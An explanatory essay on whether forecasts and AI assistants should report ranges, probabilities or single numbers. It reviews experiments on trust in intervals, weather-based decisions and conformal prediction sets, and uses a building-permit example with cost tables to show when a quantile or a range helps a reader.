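Differences in design explain much of the remaining disagreement between the studies. Yaniv and Foster's distance question paired a narrow range with one 16 times as wide, and participants knew the answer before they chose. The price-guessing game offered no ranges. Gaertig and Simmons mostly used realistic intervals, and participants chose before anyone knew the outcome.

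Trust also depends on whether people can check an adviser's accuracy. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been accurate. Someone who asks an assistant one question about a permit and learns the answer months later is in much the same position.

### Advice from software and AI

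In 10 of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies from 2023, participants believed the advice came from a statistical model, so the results may apply reasonably well to advice from software. But participants saw only a number, sometimes with an interval. An assistant usually adds a fluent explanation, which could make the interval more persuasive or distract readers from it.

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a scheduling tool that estimated their earnings. The drivers used it repeatedly for their own work. Some saw only average earnings. Others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings, which together form an 80% interval.

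Drivers trusted the tool more when it gave ranges, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by making errors more visible. Some drivers who saw ranges also saw more cautious wording, which described what a driver would earn "on average" instead of what "you will earn". This wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. Chen and colleagues divided the 51 drivers among four versions of the tool, and only 33 completed all seven days. The estimates were simple averages of past earnings, and the researchers chose not to emphasize to drivers that AI was involved.

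Drivers also trusted the tool more, by about half a point on a five-point scale, when they felt they had earned at least as much as it estimated. If the tool gives only an average, drivers will often earn less than the estimate, even on an ordinary day. A range can at least prepare them for that.

People's ratings of an AI system may also be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) asked people to estimate quantities and let them revise their answers after seeing a language model's advice. People who were more familiar with language models generally thought more highly of ChatGPT's advice, but they did not revise their estimates significantly closer to it. The 2023 studies by Gaertig and Simmons are therefore better evidence about reliance than studies that only ask people how much they trust a number.

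### What happens after a miss

A range can protect an adviser's reputation when the best guess turns out to be wrong. Teigen and colleagues told 180 students about two water experts who had forecast how much a lake would rise. One said it would "most likely" rise by 40 cm, and the other said it would "most likely" rise by 20 to 60 cm. Different groups then learned that the lake had risen by 40, 50, 60 or 70 cm.

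The students rated the single-number forecast as less correct with each extra 10 cm of error. They rated the range about equally correct at 40, 50 and 60 cm, and trusted the expert who gave it about the same amount each time. Both ratings fell at 70 cm, which was outside the range. Even then, they rated the range as more correct than the single number, which had missed by 30 cm.

People judge a range as right or wrong by whether the outcome falls inside it, even when the forecaster has said that it often won't. In another experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and another gave a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts could describe the same belief, since a bell curve that puts 50% of its probability between 4 and 7 puts about 90% between 2 and 9. When the flood extended 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which is inside the wide range but outside the narrow one, participants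 rated the wide range 6.06 out of 7 for correctness on average and the narrow range 3.17.

A more accurate best guess did not make up for a range that was too narrow either. In one version of a story, a geologist predicted that lava would most likely flow 35 km, with a range of 20 to 40 km. In another, the best guess was 25 km, with a range of 10 to 50 km. The lava flowed 45 km, which was outside the first range but inside the second. Participants considered the second forecast more correct, even though the first best guess was 10 km closer. Stating the probability of each range made no significant difference.

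This gives advisers a reason to widen their ranges. Under the permit table's probabilities, an assistant that says "2 to 40 weeks" will always be right, while one that says "10 to 24 weeks" will be wrong 5% of the time. If a permit takes 40 weeks, the first assistant will look better. But scored as 80% intervals, the ranges have average interval scores of 38 and 22, where lower is better, so the second assistant gives the better forecasts. The first assistant doesn't deserve to look better, because it avoids being wrong by telling the homeowner less.

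People notice this drawback in some situations. When participants chose which estimate of the distance to New York they liked better, they preferred the narrow one that missed, whereas participants in the flood and lava experiments were rating correctness. A homeowner might agree that "2 to 40 weeks" was correct and still ask a different assistant next time.

People can also blame an honest range too much for a single miss, and a track record might correct this. When Gaertig and Simmons showed participants how an adviser's earlier baseball predictions had turned out, the effect of adding an interval didn't change significantly. But the participants saw only about 15 past games, and most of a good model's 90% intervals would have been right.

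Users of current assistants would see more misses than that. In the news test by Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.4's 90% intervals missed about one answer in four. Someone who checked 20 such intervals would expect two misses and find about five. The experiments suggest that each miss would reduce trust in the assistant, and here that loss would be justified.

Vaguer wording could make people overlook a forecast's error. Teigen and colleagues told students about a forecast that a lake "can" rise by 60 cm, and the students still considered it fairly accurate after the lake rose 70 cm. An assistant that says a permit "can take 24 weeks" may similarly escape blame when it takes 40, although the assistant never said how likely either wait was.

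## Do people decide better with a range?

People usually make somewhat better decisions when a forecast states its uncertainty in numbers. The best evidence comes from weather experiments, and much of it concerns the probability of one event, such as a freeze, rather than a range. Ranges have improved decisions about temperature warnings, but they didn't help in an experiment on production planning.

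### Treating roads against ice

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 304 students managed a road maintenance company for 120 virtual winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. Not salting cost nothing on a mild night but $6,000 if the temperature fell to 32°F or below, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above one in six (about 17%). At the end, students received one real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000.

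One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Two others also saw the chance of a freeze, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. The fourth group saw the temperature and a recommendation to treat the roads or not, based on the 17% threshold.

The temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other. The freeze probabilities were reliable in both. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so a lucky gamble didn't count as a good decision. For the 150 students who started with the more accurate temperature forecasts, the table shows how much more their decisions cost per day than the best possible ones.

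| Forecast | Extra cost with small errors | Extra cost with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

Over both halves, the two groups that saw the chance of a freeze did significantly better than the group that saw only a temperature. The recommendation didn't help significantly, although a student who followed it every day would have had no extra cost. An assistant that only tells a homeowner to "allow 24 weeks" might not help much either.

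The advantage disappeared among the students who began with the larger errors. Among these students, all four groups did about equally well, even after the forecasts improved.

No group did well in absolute terms. Treating the roads every day would have cost only $76 a day more than the best decisions in the half with small errors, and nothing extra in the other half. The prize may partly explain this, since a student who always treated the roads would finish with exactly $24,000 and win nothing. All the groups were offered the same prize, so comparing them is still fair.

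Students who saw the chance of a freeze wasted less money on unnecessary treatment, but they often took too little care when the chance was low. When the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. Of the 155 students who saw percentages or frequencies, only two reported comparing the cost of treatment with the penalty. A homeowner told of a one-in-five chance of waiting 24 weeks or more for a permit might also dismiss it, even if a late permit would be very expensive.

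Studies of tornado warnings found a similar limit. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes two that compared colored probability maps with ordinary warnings. The maps made people more likely to protect themselves where the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%, but had little effect below that.

### Temperature ranges

A road manager needs the probability of a freeze, and has to work it out if the forecast gives only a range. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013), Joslyn and Savelli report experiments in which some participants saw a best forecast for the day's high and the night's low, each with an 80% interval, and others saw only the best forecasts. Participants with intervals made better decisions about issuing freeze warnings, because they could see whether the freezing point lay inside the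 interval. According to the paper, they were also more decisive and better at identifying unreliable forecasts.

People who see only a point forecast don't assume it is exact. In the road experiment, students most often said they would start treating the roads at 34°F, two degrees above freezing. *Boater Safety*, a survey of 166 recreational boaters around Puget Sound, also found that the boaters understood single-number forecasts to be uncertain. In earlier work, Joslyn and Savelli found that people even expect larger errors in forecasts for times further ahead.

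But people may misjudge the size of the error. When Joslyn and Savelli asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them, those without an interval gave a wider range than those with one. People given the interval therefore learned that the forecast was more precise than they would have assumed. A homeowner has much less experience with permits than with weather, and may misjudge both the size and the direction of the likely error.

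Seeing uncertainty also helped people decide when to be at a bus stop in a 2018 experiment that Joslyn and Savelli review. Participants made better decisions when they saw the probabilities of different arrival times than when they saw a single time. Some versions showed the probabilities in charts. In a plain-text version, participants read that the bus would arrive in 9 minutes, with about an 85% chance that it would take at least 7. The text worked as well as the charts at some probability levels, although two of the charts did best overall.

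That text gives a best guess and the one bound that matters to someone who doesn't want to miss the bus. For a homeowner about to book a builder, the equivalent would be "about 12 weeks, with a 95% chance of having it by week 24".

### How people misread ranges

In the temperature experiments, 36% of the people who saw the interval drawn as a bracket thought its upper end was the daytime high and its lower end the nighttime low. They made this mistake even though a key beside the bracket explained each number. Joslyn and Savelli call it a deterministic construal error, which means mistaking a display of uncertainty for a definite quantity. It led some participants to make worse decisions about heat and freeze warnings.

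The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a reversed bracket and a key inside the forecast, but people misread these about as often as the original. Some also misread a version with a plus-or-minus sign. When the researchers replaced the drawing with text, 94% of participants identified the high and low temperatures correctly.

This is encouraging for assistants, which mostly answer in text, but people can misread text too. In a German survey, most respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Similarly, a homeowner could take "10 to 16 weeks" to mean 10 weeks for a simple extension and 16 for a complicated one.

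Some studies suggest that people assume the values inside a range follow a bell curve, and others that people treat all the values as about equally likely. Joslyn and Savelli cite *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) as evidence for the second view. Rinne and Mazzocco gave people intervals for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns.

If a forecast follows a bell curve, readers who treat all values in an interval as equally likely make a larger mistake at higher confidence levels. They would assume that the middle half of the interval holds 50% of the probability inside it. The actual share is 60% for an 80% interval, which is close to their assumption, and 71% for a 95% interval. Adding a best guess should help, because it shows where the most likely values are.

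Some readers assume the outcome can't fall outside the range, as some did with the Bank of England's early inflation charts. Experts can also misunderstand what an interval means. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some applied papers describe the coverage of conformal prediction as "personalized", although coverage is an average over many cases.

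People may also focus on one end of a range. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked people to forecast demand for a product and decide how much to produce. Some received only past sales, and others also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. Those with scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They tended to focus on the scenario that matched the latest sales figure, such as the optimistic one when that figure was above average. A reader who has just seen news of rapid growth might similarly focus on the high end of GPT-5.1's range for Montréal's population, which also came from two scenarios.

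The evidence doesn't favor any one kind of chart. In a shipping experiment that Joslyn and Savelli review, people made similar decisions whether they saw the uncertainty in ice thickness as text or in one of three charts. A chart with a separate line for each possible outcome made the forecast seem more uncertain than the others did. But *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* recommends that kind of chart because people's probability estimates were least biased with it.

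### When a range doesn't help

In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (2010), Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson asked participants how much of a product to make for the following week. For some participants, making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, and for others the costs were reversed. Each participant received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals didn't improve decisions, and participants given an interval adjusted less to the unequal costs than those given a point forecast.

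The intervals may have failed because they didn't show the number that participants needed. When a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the best amount to make is the one that demand has a two-thirds chance of staying below. If demand follows a bell curve, this amount is about two-thirds of the way from the center of the 50% interval to its upper bound, but only about a fifth of the way to the upper bound of the 95% interval. Few people could work this out in their heads. The road managers, by contrast, saw the probability of the event that would cost them money.

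The intervals did contain useful information. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson calculated that people would make nearly optimal decisions if they applied a simple rule to 85% intervals. An assistant that knows the costs could apply the rule itself and recommend an amount, but the road experiment suggests it should also explain the risk.

### Lists of possible answers

When the answer is a category instead of a number, such as the type of object in a photo, conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers called a prediction set. A longer list means the model is less certain, just as a wider range does.

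*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these lists with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photos shown for less than a quarter of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the prediction sets were shorter on average and varied in length.

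Participants with prediction sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw the top three answers. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. They didn't consistently make people faster, and on two of the three tasks the model's first choice was right more often than the people using its output.

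In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) got less favorable results with 600 people. On ordinary images, people were no more accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top answers and their probabilities, and sometimes they were less accurate. The sets did better on images that the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur, snow or frost. On those images, the model's probabilities were less reliable and its prediction sets were longer.

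The two experiments compared prediction sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues used the top three answers without probabilities or a ranking, so participants chose from an unranked list either way. Zhang and colleagues used top answers with probabilities, which were well calibrated on ordinary images. A best guess with a reliable probability therefore seems at least as useful as a prediction set, but a prediction set can be safer on unfamiliar inputs.

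A prediction set lists possible answers without showing which is most likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear how a person should choose among them, unless the aim is to avoid the worst possible outcome. A range without a best guess has the same weakness.

Some decision support systems give people a list of possible answers and require them to choose from it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, note that this requirement can raise average accuracy but harm people who would have been right on their own. For the same reason, a homeowner who knows that the planning office has a long backlog should be free to plan for a longer wait than the assistant's upper bound.

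### Do people rely less on an AI when it is uncertain?

The evidence is mixed on whether showing uncertainty helps people follow a model when it is likely to be right and check its answer when it isn't.

Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the prediction sets contained the right answer, and participants chose from the sets at nearly the same rate. In the emotion task, both figures were 92%. These matching rates don't show that participants relied on the sets well, because the sets they rejected may not have been the wrong ones. Someone who can't tell which sets are wrong does best by always choosing from them, since most sets rejected at random would contain the right answer.

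In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants made decisions with the help of a language model. They agreed with it 73.0% of the time when shown how uncertain it was about each token, and 67.4% when shown no uncertainty. With the token display, they agreed with 89% of the model's right answers and 57% of its wrong ones. None of the displays tested significantly changed how strongly agreement depended on whether the model was right, so the token display increased agreement without clearly making people more selective.

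*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) suggests the same for numerical estimates. People made an estimate, saw a model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Final estimates were furthest from the model's in the group shown no uncertainty, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. This is consistent with Gaertig and Simmons's finding that adding an interval makes people slightly more likely to follow advice, whether or not the advice is good.

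People seem to use information about uncertainty better when they can compare sources. In a 2018 experiment that Joslyn and Savelli describe, participants combined conflicting readings from several sensors. Those who saw each sensor's uncertainty gave more weight to the reliable ones, while those who saw only single numbers tended to take a simple average. If an assistant and the planning office each gave a homeowner an estimate with a range, the homeowner could likewise give more weight to the more reliable one.

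More accurate probabilities may not be enough to change what people do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that people's decisions followed a model's predictions more closely only after the displayed probabilities were also adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and losses. The adjustment compensates for those misjudgments, so an assistant that used it would state probabilities that differ from its own estimates.

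### When the range is too narrow

The benefits in the road experiment may not carry over to less reliable forecasts. LeClerc's freeze probabilities closely matched how often freezes occurred, but language models' intervals are usually too narrow. Experiments that give people overly narrow intervals and measure their decisions are hard to find.

In the road game, an interval that is too narrow could lead to a bad decision. Suppose the best forecast is 35°F and the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4°F. A calibrated 90% interval would run from 28.4 to 41.6°F, and the chance of a freeze would be 23%, so the manager should treat the roads. A model whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 75% of the time, as GPT-5.4's did in the news test, might give 30.4 to 39.6°F. A manager who calculated the chance of a freeze from that interval would get 14% and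 leave the roads untreated, at an expected cost of almost $1,400, compared with $1,000 for treating them.

A manager might avoid this mistake by using a cruder rule, such as treating the roads whenever the interval includes 32°F. Both intervals do, so this rule would lead to the right choice with either one.

An overly narrow interval could be even worse than a single number. In the temperature experiments, people without an interval allowed for a wide range of outcomes, and seeing an interval led them to expect a narrower range. That helped because the intervals were realistic. If an assistant's interval is too narrow, people who were reasonably cautious could become overconfident. They may not notice the problem, since Zhang and colleagues found that participants tended to rely too much on predictions even when these were poorly calibrated.

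*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) suggests that unreliable probabilities don't always do harm. Participants judged how likely it was that cells were blasts, a type of immature blood cell, and their probabilities were too low at first. On a measure of this bias where 0 means no bias, the group given the AI's original, miscalibrated probabilities moved from 0.126 in the first phase to −0.034 in the third, and the group given recalibrated probabilities moved from 0.076 to −0.007. Both groups ended close to zero, but the first group started with more bias.

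A model's errors could improve people's judgment if they offset an opposite bias in people. This is less likely with intervals, because models and people both tend to make them too narrow.

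## When is a single number the better answer?

Many tasks can use only one number. A spreadsheet cell holds one value, a shop orders one quantity, and a builder needs one start date. Someone who receives a range still has to pick a number from it, and people in the production-planning experiment chose no better when given a range than when given a point forecast. An assistant that knows what the number is for could pick it for the user.

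### Choosing a number when errors have unequal costs

Suppose the homeowner must book the builder today. If the permit arrives after the booked date, the crew sits idle, which costs $900 a week. If it arrives before, each week of waiting costs $100 because the work could have started sooner. The permit table's probabilities give these average costs, in hundreds of dollars.

| Booked date | Average cost of late permits | Average cost of early permits | Total |
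|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks (mode) | 47.7 | 0.0 | 47.7 |
| 12 weeks (median) | 36.0 | 0.7 | 36.7 |
| 15.3 weeks (mean) | 24.1 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| 24 weeks (0.9 quantile) | 7.2 | 9.5 | 16.7 |
| 40 weeks | 0.0 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

The best date is 24 weeks. These costs are ten times the pinball loss at the 0.9 level, so the 0.9 quantile has the lowest average. For any pair of costs, the level of the best quantile is:

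cost of a week's underestimate ÷ (cost of a week's underestimate + cost of a week's overestimate)

Here that is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9.

An assistant that knows the costs can therefore answer "24 weeks" alone. But it needs the distribution to find that number, and the number suits only people with similar costs. Suppose a neighbor's bank starts charging interest on a construction loan as soon as the permit arrives, so that each week the permit is earlier than planned costs 9 and each week it is later costs 1. The neighbor should plan for 10 weeks, at an average cost of 5.3, compared with 86.3 for a 24-week plan.

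The person asking can also choose the quantile, for instance by requesting a date that is 90% safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, gives similar advice for officials who want to hear "safe" or "not safe" instead of a probability. Scientists can give that answer if the officials define in advance how certain "safe" has to be.

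For some purposes, the mean is enough. A property developer who applies for 100 permits and pays $100 in storage for each week of waiting on each permit should expect to pay $153,000. Using the median would give $120,000, which is far too low. If the waits are independent, the total will typically be within about 5% of the estimate, so a range adds little. Similarly, the statistician Andrew Gelman says in a comment on Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) that going by the expected value usually works for long series of small decisions that people can keep adjusting.

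The mean fails when the cost isn't proportional to the wait. If storage is free for 20 weeks and then costs $1,000 a week, a spreadsheet that uses 15.3 weeks will show no charge, although the average charge is $1,600. Gelman gives the example of an election forecast in which a candidate gets 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. He writes that reducing this to "the candidate will lose" would be terrible. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the candidate has a 37% chance of winning.

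A single forecast can still serve people with different aims if it contains enough detail. *High-dimensional prediction for sequential decision making* describes a method for publishing one shared prediction that many decision-makers can act on directly. The method corrects the prediction's bias in the situations that matter to each of them. Such a prediction can have many components, and for the homeowner and the neighbor it would have to include more than one waiting time.

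### Do intervals claim more than forecasters know?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that prediction intervals are worth much, even to people who have time to read them. Recht (2026) argues in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* that their probabilities depend on a chain of modeling choices that nobody can verify. Forecasters often assume that errors follow a bell curve, estimate its spread, and extend the interval two standard deviations either side of the prediction. If the assumption is wrong, the interval is wrong too, and there is no second interval to measure that risk.

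The choice of model is partly arbitrary, because different models can be about equally accurate. *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conformal interval doesn't reflect this choice. One permit model might give "8 to 20 weeks" and an equally accurate one "12 to 26 weeks".

But a point estimate depends on the same choices and gives the reader no hint of them. In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman accepts that no interval captures everything a forecaster doesn't know, but often finds an interval more useful than a point estimate alone. For repeated forecasts, anyone with the records can also measure how often the intervals contained the outcome, without verifying any assumptions. Recht's objection is much stronger for one-off forecasts, such as the effect of a new law, because they have no comparable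 record.

The economist Charles Manski has the opposite complaint about such forecasts. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019), the article that Recht's post attacks, he criticizes "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions based on weak assumptions and limited data. His main example in *The lure of incredible certitude* (2019) is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal budget. In 2017 it estimated that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the figure was uncertain but gave no range.

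The economist Alan Auerbach wrote in 1996 that tax revenue forecasters could often honestly report half or twice their published estimate. For the health care bill, that range would be about $170 billion to $670 billion. Manski proposes that the office publish the 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles, or a fan chart like the Bank of England's, and keep a point estimate if Congress needs one.

He makes an exception for accounting. A government can't divide money among states using a range of population estimates, so everyone has to accept one figure for each state. But he thinks the people who produce these figures should still explain how uncertain they are.

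#### Does the interval change the decision?

Recht also argues that, outside forecasting contests, it is unclear how an interval changes a policy decision. Knowing the chance of rain helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, but he finds a range for economic growth much harder to act on.

A single number is often the better answer, for example when all the likely outcomes lead to the same plan. Suppose someone is waiting for a building permit and their builder can't start before week 26. The plan is the same whether the permit takes 10, 12, 16 or 24 weeks, so the most useful number is the probability that it arrives in time: "There's a 95% chance you'll have the permit before your builder is free."

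Hullman quotes an earlier argument by Recht that point predictions are nearly good enough when people can correct their mistakes. If the builder will move the date at no charge, "12 weeks" is almost as useful as a range. Gelman replies that this can't be true in general, since one big decision with little room to adapt is different from many small ones. Another commenter notes that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining options are usually worse than those available at the start.

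Manski points out that people who treat one number as certain overlook the value of spreading their risk and paying for more information. With costs of 9 and 1, a homeowner who knew the exact date in advance would save an average of 16.7, or $1,670, compared with planning for 24 weeks. It could therefore be worth paying a consultant a few hundred dollars to find out more, but a homeowner who believed "12 weeks" was certain would see no reason to do so.

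Manski also works out when it is safe to act on one forecast without considering the alternatives. Score every outcome from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, and g the gap between the best action and the next best if it is. Choosing a different action loses at least g when the forecast is right and gains at most 1 when it is wrong, so considering the alternatives can add no more than:

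(1 − p) − p × g

With p at 0.9 and g at 0.2, the result is below zero, so further analysis would gain nothing. "12 weeks" has a probability of only 0.25, so the limit is at least 0.5 however large the gap. The homeowner therefore can't rule out that more analysis would help, though this doesn't prove that it would.

#### Can an interval be wrong?

Recht's third objection is that probabilities let forecasters hedge so that nobody can prove them wrong. In *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026), he adds that modelers who fall back on "we said there was a chance" fail to learn from disasters.

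A forecaster can use this excuse for a single miss, but not for a long run of them. "About 12 weeks" is harder to test than an interval because it doesn't specify how large an error would make it wrong. But the homeowner sees only one forecast, and only the developer is likely to have a record long enough to judge the assistant.

Recht doesn't defend bare point estimates either. *Into the Waves* (2026) criticizes the Imperial College report of March 2020 on COVID-19, which estimated 510,000 British deaths if the government did nothing, 250,000 under moderate measures and 20,000 under a strict shutdown. The report gave no error bars, although its figures came from a simulation with more than 900 parameters, almost all of them unknown. In *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), he prefers to imagine what might go wrong and plan how to respond.

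The Bank of England has moved away from fan charts, which Manski had held up as a model. In its response to Bernanke's review, the Bank of England (2024) conceded that the charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks. It later switched to scenarios, a change that former members of its rate-setting committee support, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*.

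Scenarios don't show how likely each outcome is, or whether something else might happen. Danske Bank's *Bank of England Review* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Bank's central projection for inflation one year ahead was 2.6%, lower than in any of the three scenarios it had published in April. The 2.6% was itself a forecast, but anyone who had treated the April scenarios as limits would have had to revise their plans within three months.

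### Is a wrong probability worse than none?

Recht's doubts about unverifiable probabilities apply directly to language models. In Qin and Andriushchenko's news test, GPT-5.4's 90% intervals contained the true answer 75% of the time, so the "90%" is a kind of false precision.

Removing the label would leave readers to guess how reliable the range is. A developer could relabel the intervals "about 75%", but that label would be right only on average, because coverage was much lower for large numbers.

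An interval can be much more useful than a point estimate even when its stated coverage is wrong. Suppose permit waits in another town follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 weeks and a standard deviation of 5. A model gets the center right but makes its intervals 30% too narrow, so its 90% intervals cover only 75% of waits. With costs of 9 and 1, a homeowner there would face these average costs.

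| Plan | Weeks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's best guess | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| The model's 0.9 quantile | 24.5 | 9.5 |
| The true 0.9 quantile | 26.4 | 8.8 |

The flawed quantile provides more than 90% of the possible saving if the homeowner would otherwise plan for exactly 20 weeks. Someone who already adds a generous margin could do worse after seeing the narrow interval.

Recht jokes that a good engineer just doubles the error bars. In this example, doubling the width would raise coverage from 75% to 98%, but widening the intervals by 43% would be enough to restore 90%. Neither adjustment would help much if the model had confused millions with billions, and the best guess would be useless too.

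### What a range costs the reader

Ranges take up space and attention. An answer with ten figures becomes hard to read if each has two bounds and a probability. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a study of the debate over minimum alcohol prices in the UK, quotes an academic who doesn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35" and would settle for an acknowledgment that the figure is a model estimate.

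A range of 5 to 75 fewer deaths is wide, but it still suggests that the policy saves lives. Whether that is enough depends on the decision. It might justify a free measure but not an expensive one that is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 30 deaths.

A long answer can also hide the important information. *Fostering trustworthy information* notes that readers can find it hard to tell which uncertainties matter and which are academic details. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* says that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, and that a list of every uncertainty won't necessarily help them. It recommends identifying the uncertainties that matter most for the decision. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that hesitant expert advice can also lose out to overstated claims.

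None of this shows that people can't cope with ranges, a claim for which Manski found little support. According to surveys he cites, no more than about 7% of people ever have generalized anxiety disorder, the condition that psychologists link to a severe intolerance of uncertainty. He also repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Johnson may have had a good reason to want one number, but the story isn't evidence about people in general.

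A range is unnecessary when every value in it would lead to the same choice. If a drive will take 38 to 42 minutes and the driver plans to leave an hour early, "about 40 minutes" is enough. Even a range this narrow can be worth giving to someone catching a train, since four minutes could be important to them.

Sometimes the main cause of the uncertainty is more useful than the bounds. Suppose the permits in the table that take 24 or 40 weeks are exactly the ones where the planning office asks for new drawings. The assistant could then say, "It should take about 12 weeks, unless the office asks for new drawings, which happens one time in five and means at least 24 weeks." The homeowner would then know what to prevent, which they couldn't learn from "10 to 24 weeks." They also need the "one time in five" to judge how much to spend on checking the drawings.

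### Matching the format to the request

An assistant can combine a number with some indication of uncertainty in several ways.

| Format | Answer about the permit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded number | "About 12 weeks" | Gives no warning of long delays |
| Number, with a range on request | "About 12 weeks. I can give you a range if you're planning around it." | Helps only people who ask |
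| Median and interval | "About 12 weeks, with a 95% chance of 10 to 24" | Needs a reliable probability |
| Scenarios | "10 to 16 weeks if the drawings pass, 24 or more if they don't" | Doesn't show how likely each case is |

A rounded number is usually enough for a quick estimate. If someone is only wondering whether to build an extension, the assistant can say "about 12 weeks, but some take twice as long" and give more detail if asked. If it offers a range on request, it should work out the range before giving the number, because models' stated confidence is higher for answers presented as their own.

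A budget needs a single figure on each line, but the total should have a range. Suppose a renovation has nine items, each expected to cost $10,000, with an 80% interval of $8,000 to $12,000. Adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives $72,000 to $108,000. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, this range is far too wide, because some items will cost more than expected and others less. The 80% interval for the total is then $84,000 to $96,000, so a homeowner who wants to be 90% sure of having enough money should set aside $96,000. If one cause, such as the price of labor, moves all nine costs together, the wider range is correct and the homeowner needs $108,000 to be equally sure. The assistant therefore needs to mention any cause that could move the costs together.

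A single number is a poor way to give a medical prognosis, because patients differ and the decisions can be hard to reverse. A patient told that recovery from an operation takes "six weeks" could promise an employer a return date that they are quite likely to miss. But a range alone may not be enough. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomized trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, cites earlier research in which ranges increased worry and reduced understanding, so its own announcement combined a range with an explanation of why the effect was uncertain. The trial found that unwarranted certainty can do damage later, although its design couldn't show how much of the result was due to the range and how much to the explanation.

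The assistant could give the patient a typical recovery time, a range, and the main reason some people take longer. It should also make clear that the figures describe patients in general. The patient's doctor may know something that makes a much shorter or longer recovery likely.

The format is strictest in an automated pipeline, where one program passes the assistant's answer to another. A program written to accept one number may crash on "10 to 24 weeks", or may read only the 10. The developer should specify the unit and the quantity, such as "the 0.9 quantile of the wait, in weeks". If several programs use the forecast, the pipeline can store the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles in separate fields, so that a booking program can use 24 weeks while a progress page shows 12. It can also record the actual wait when each permit arrives, so the developer can check coverage and correct later forecasts.
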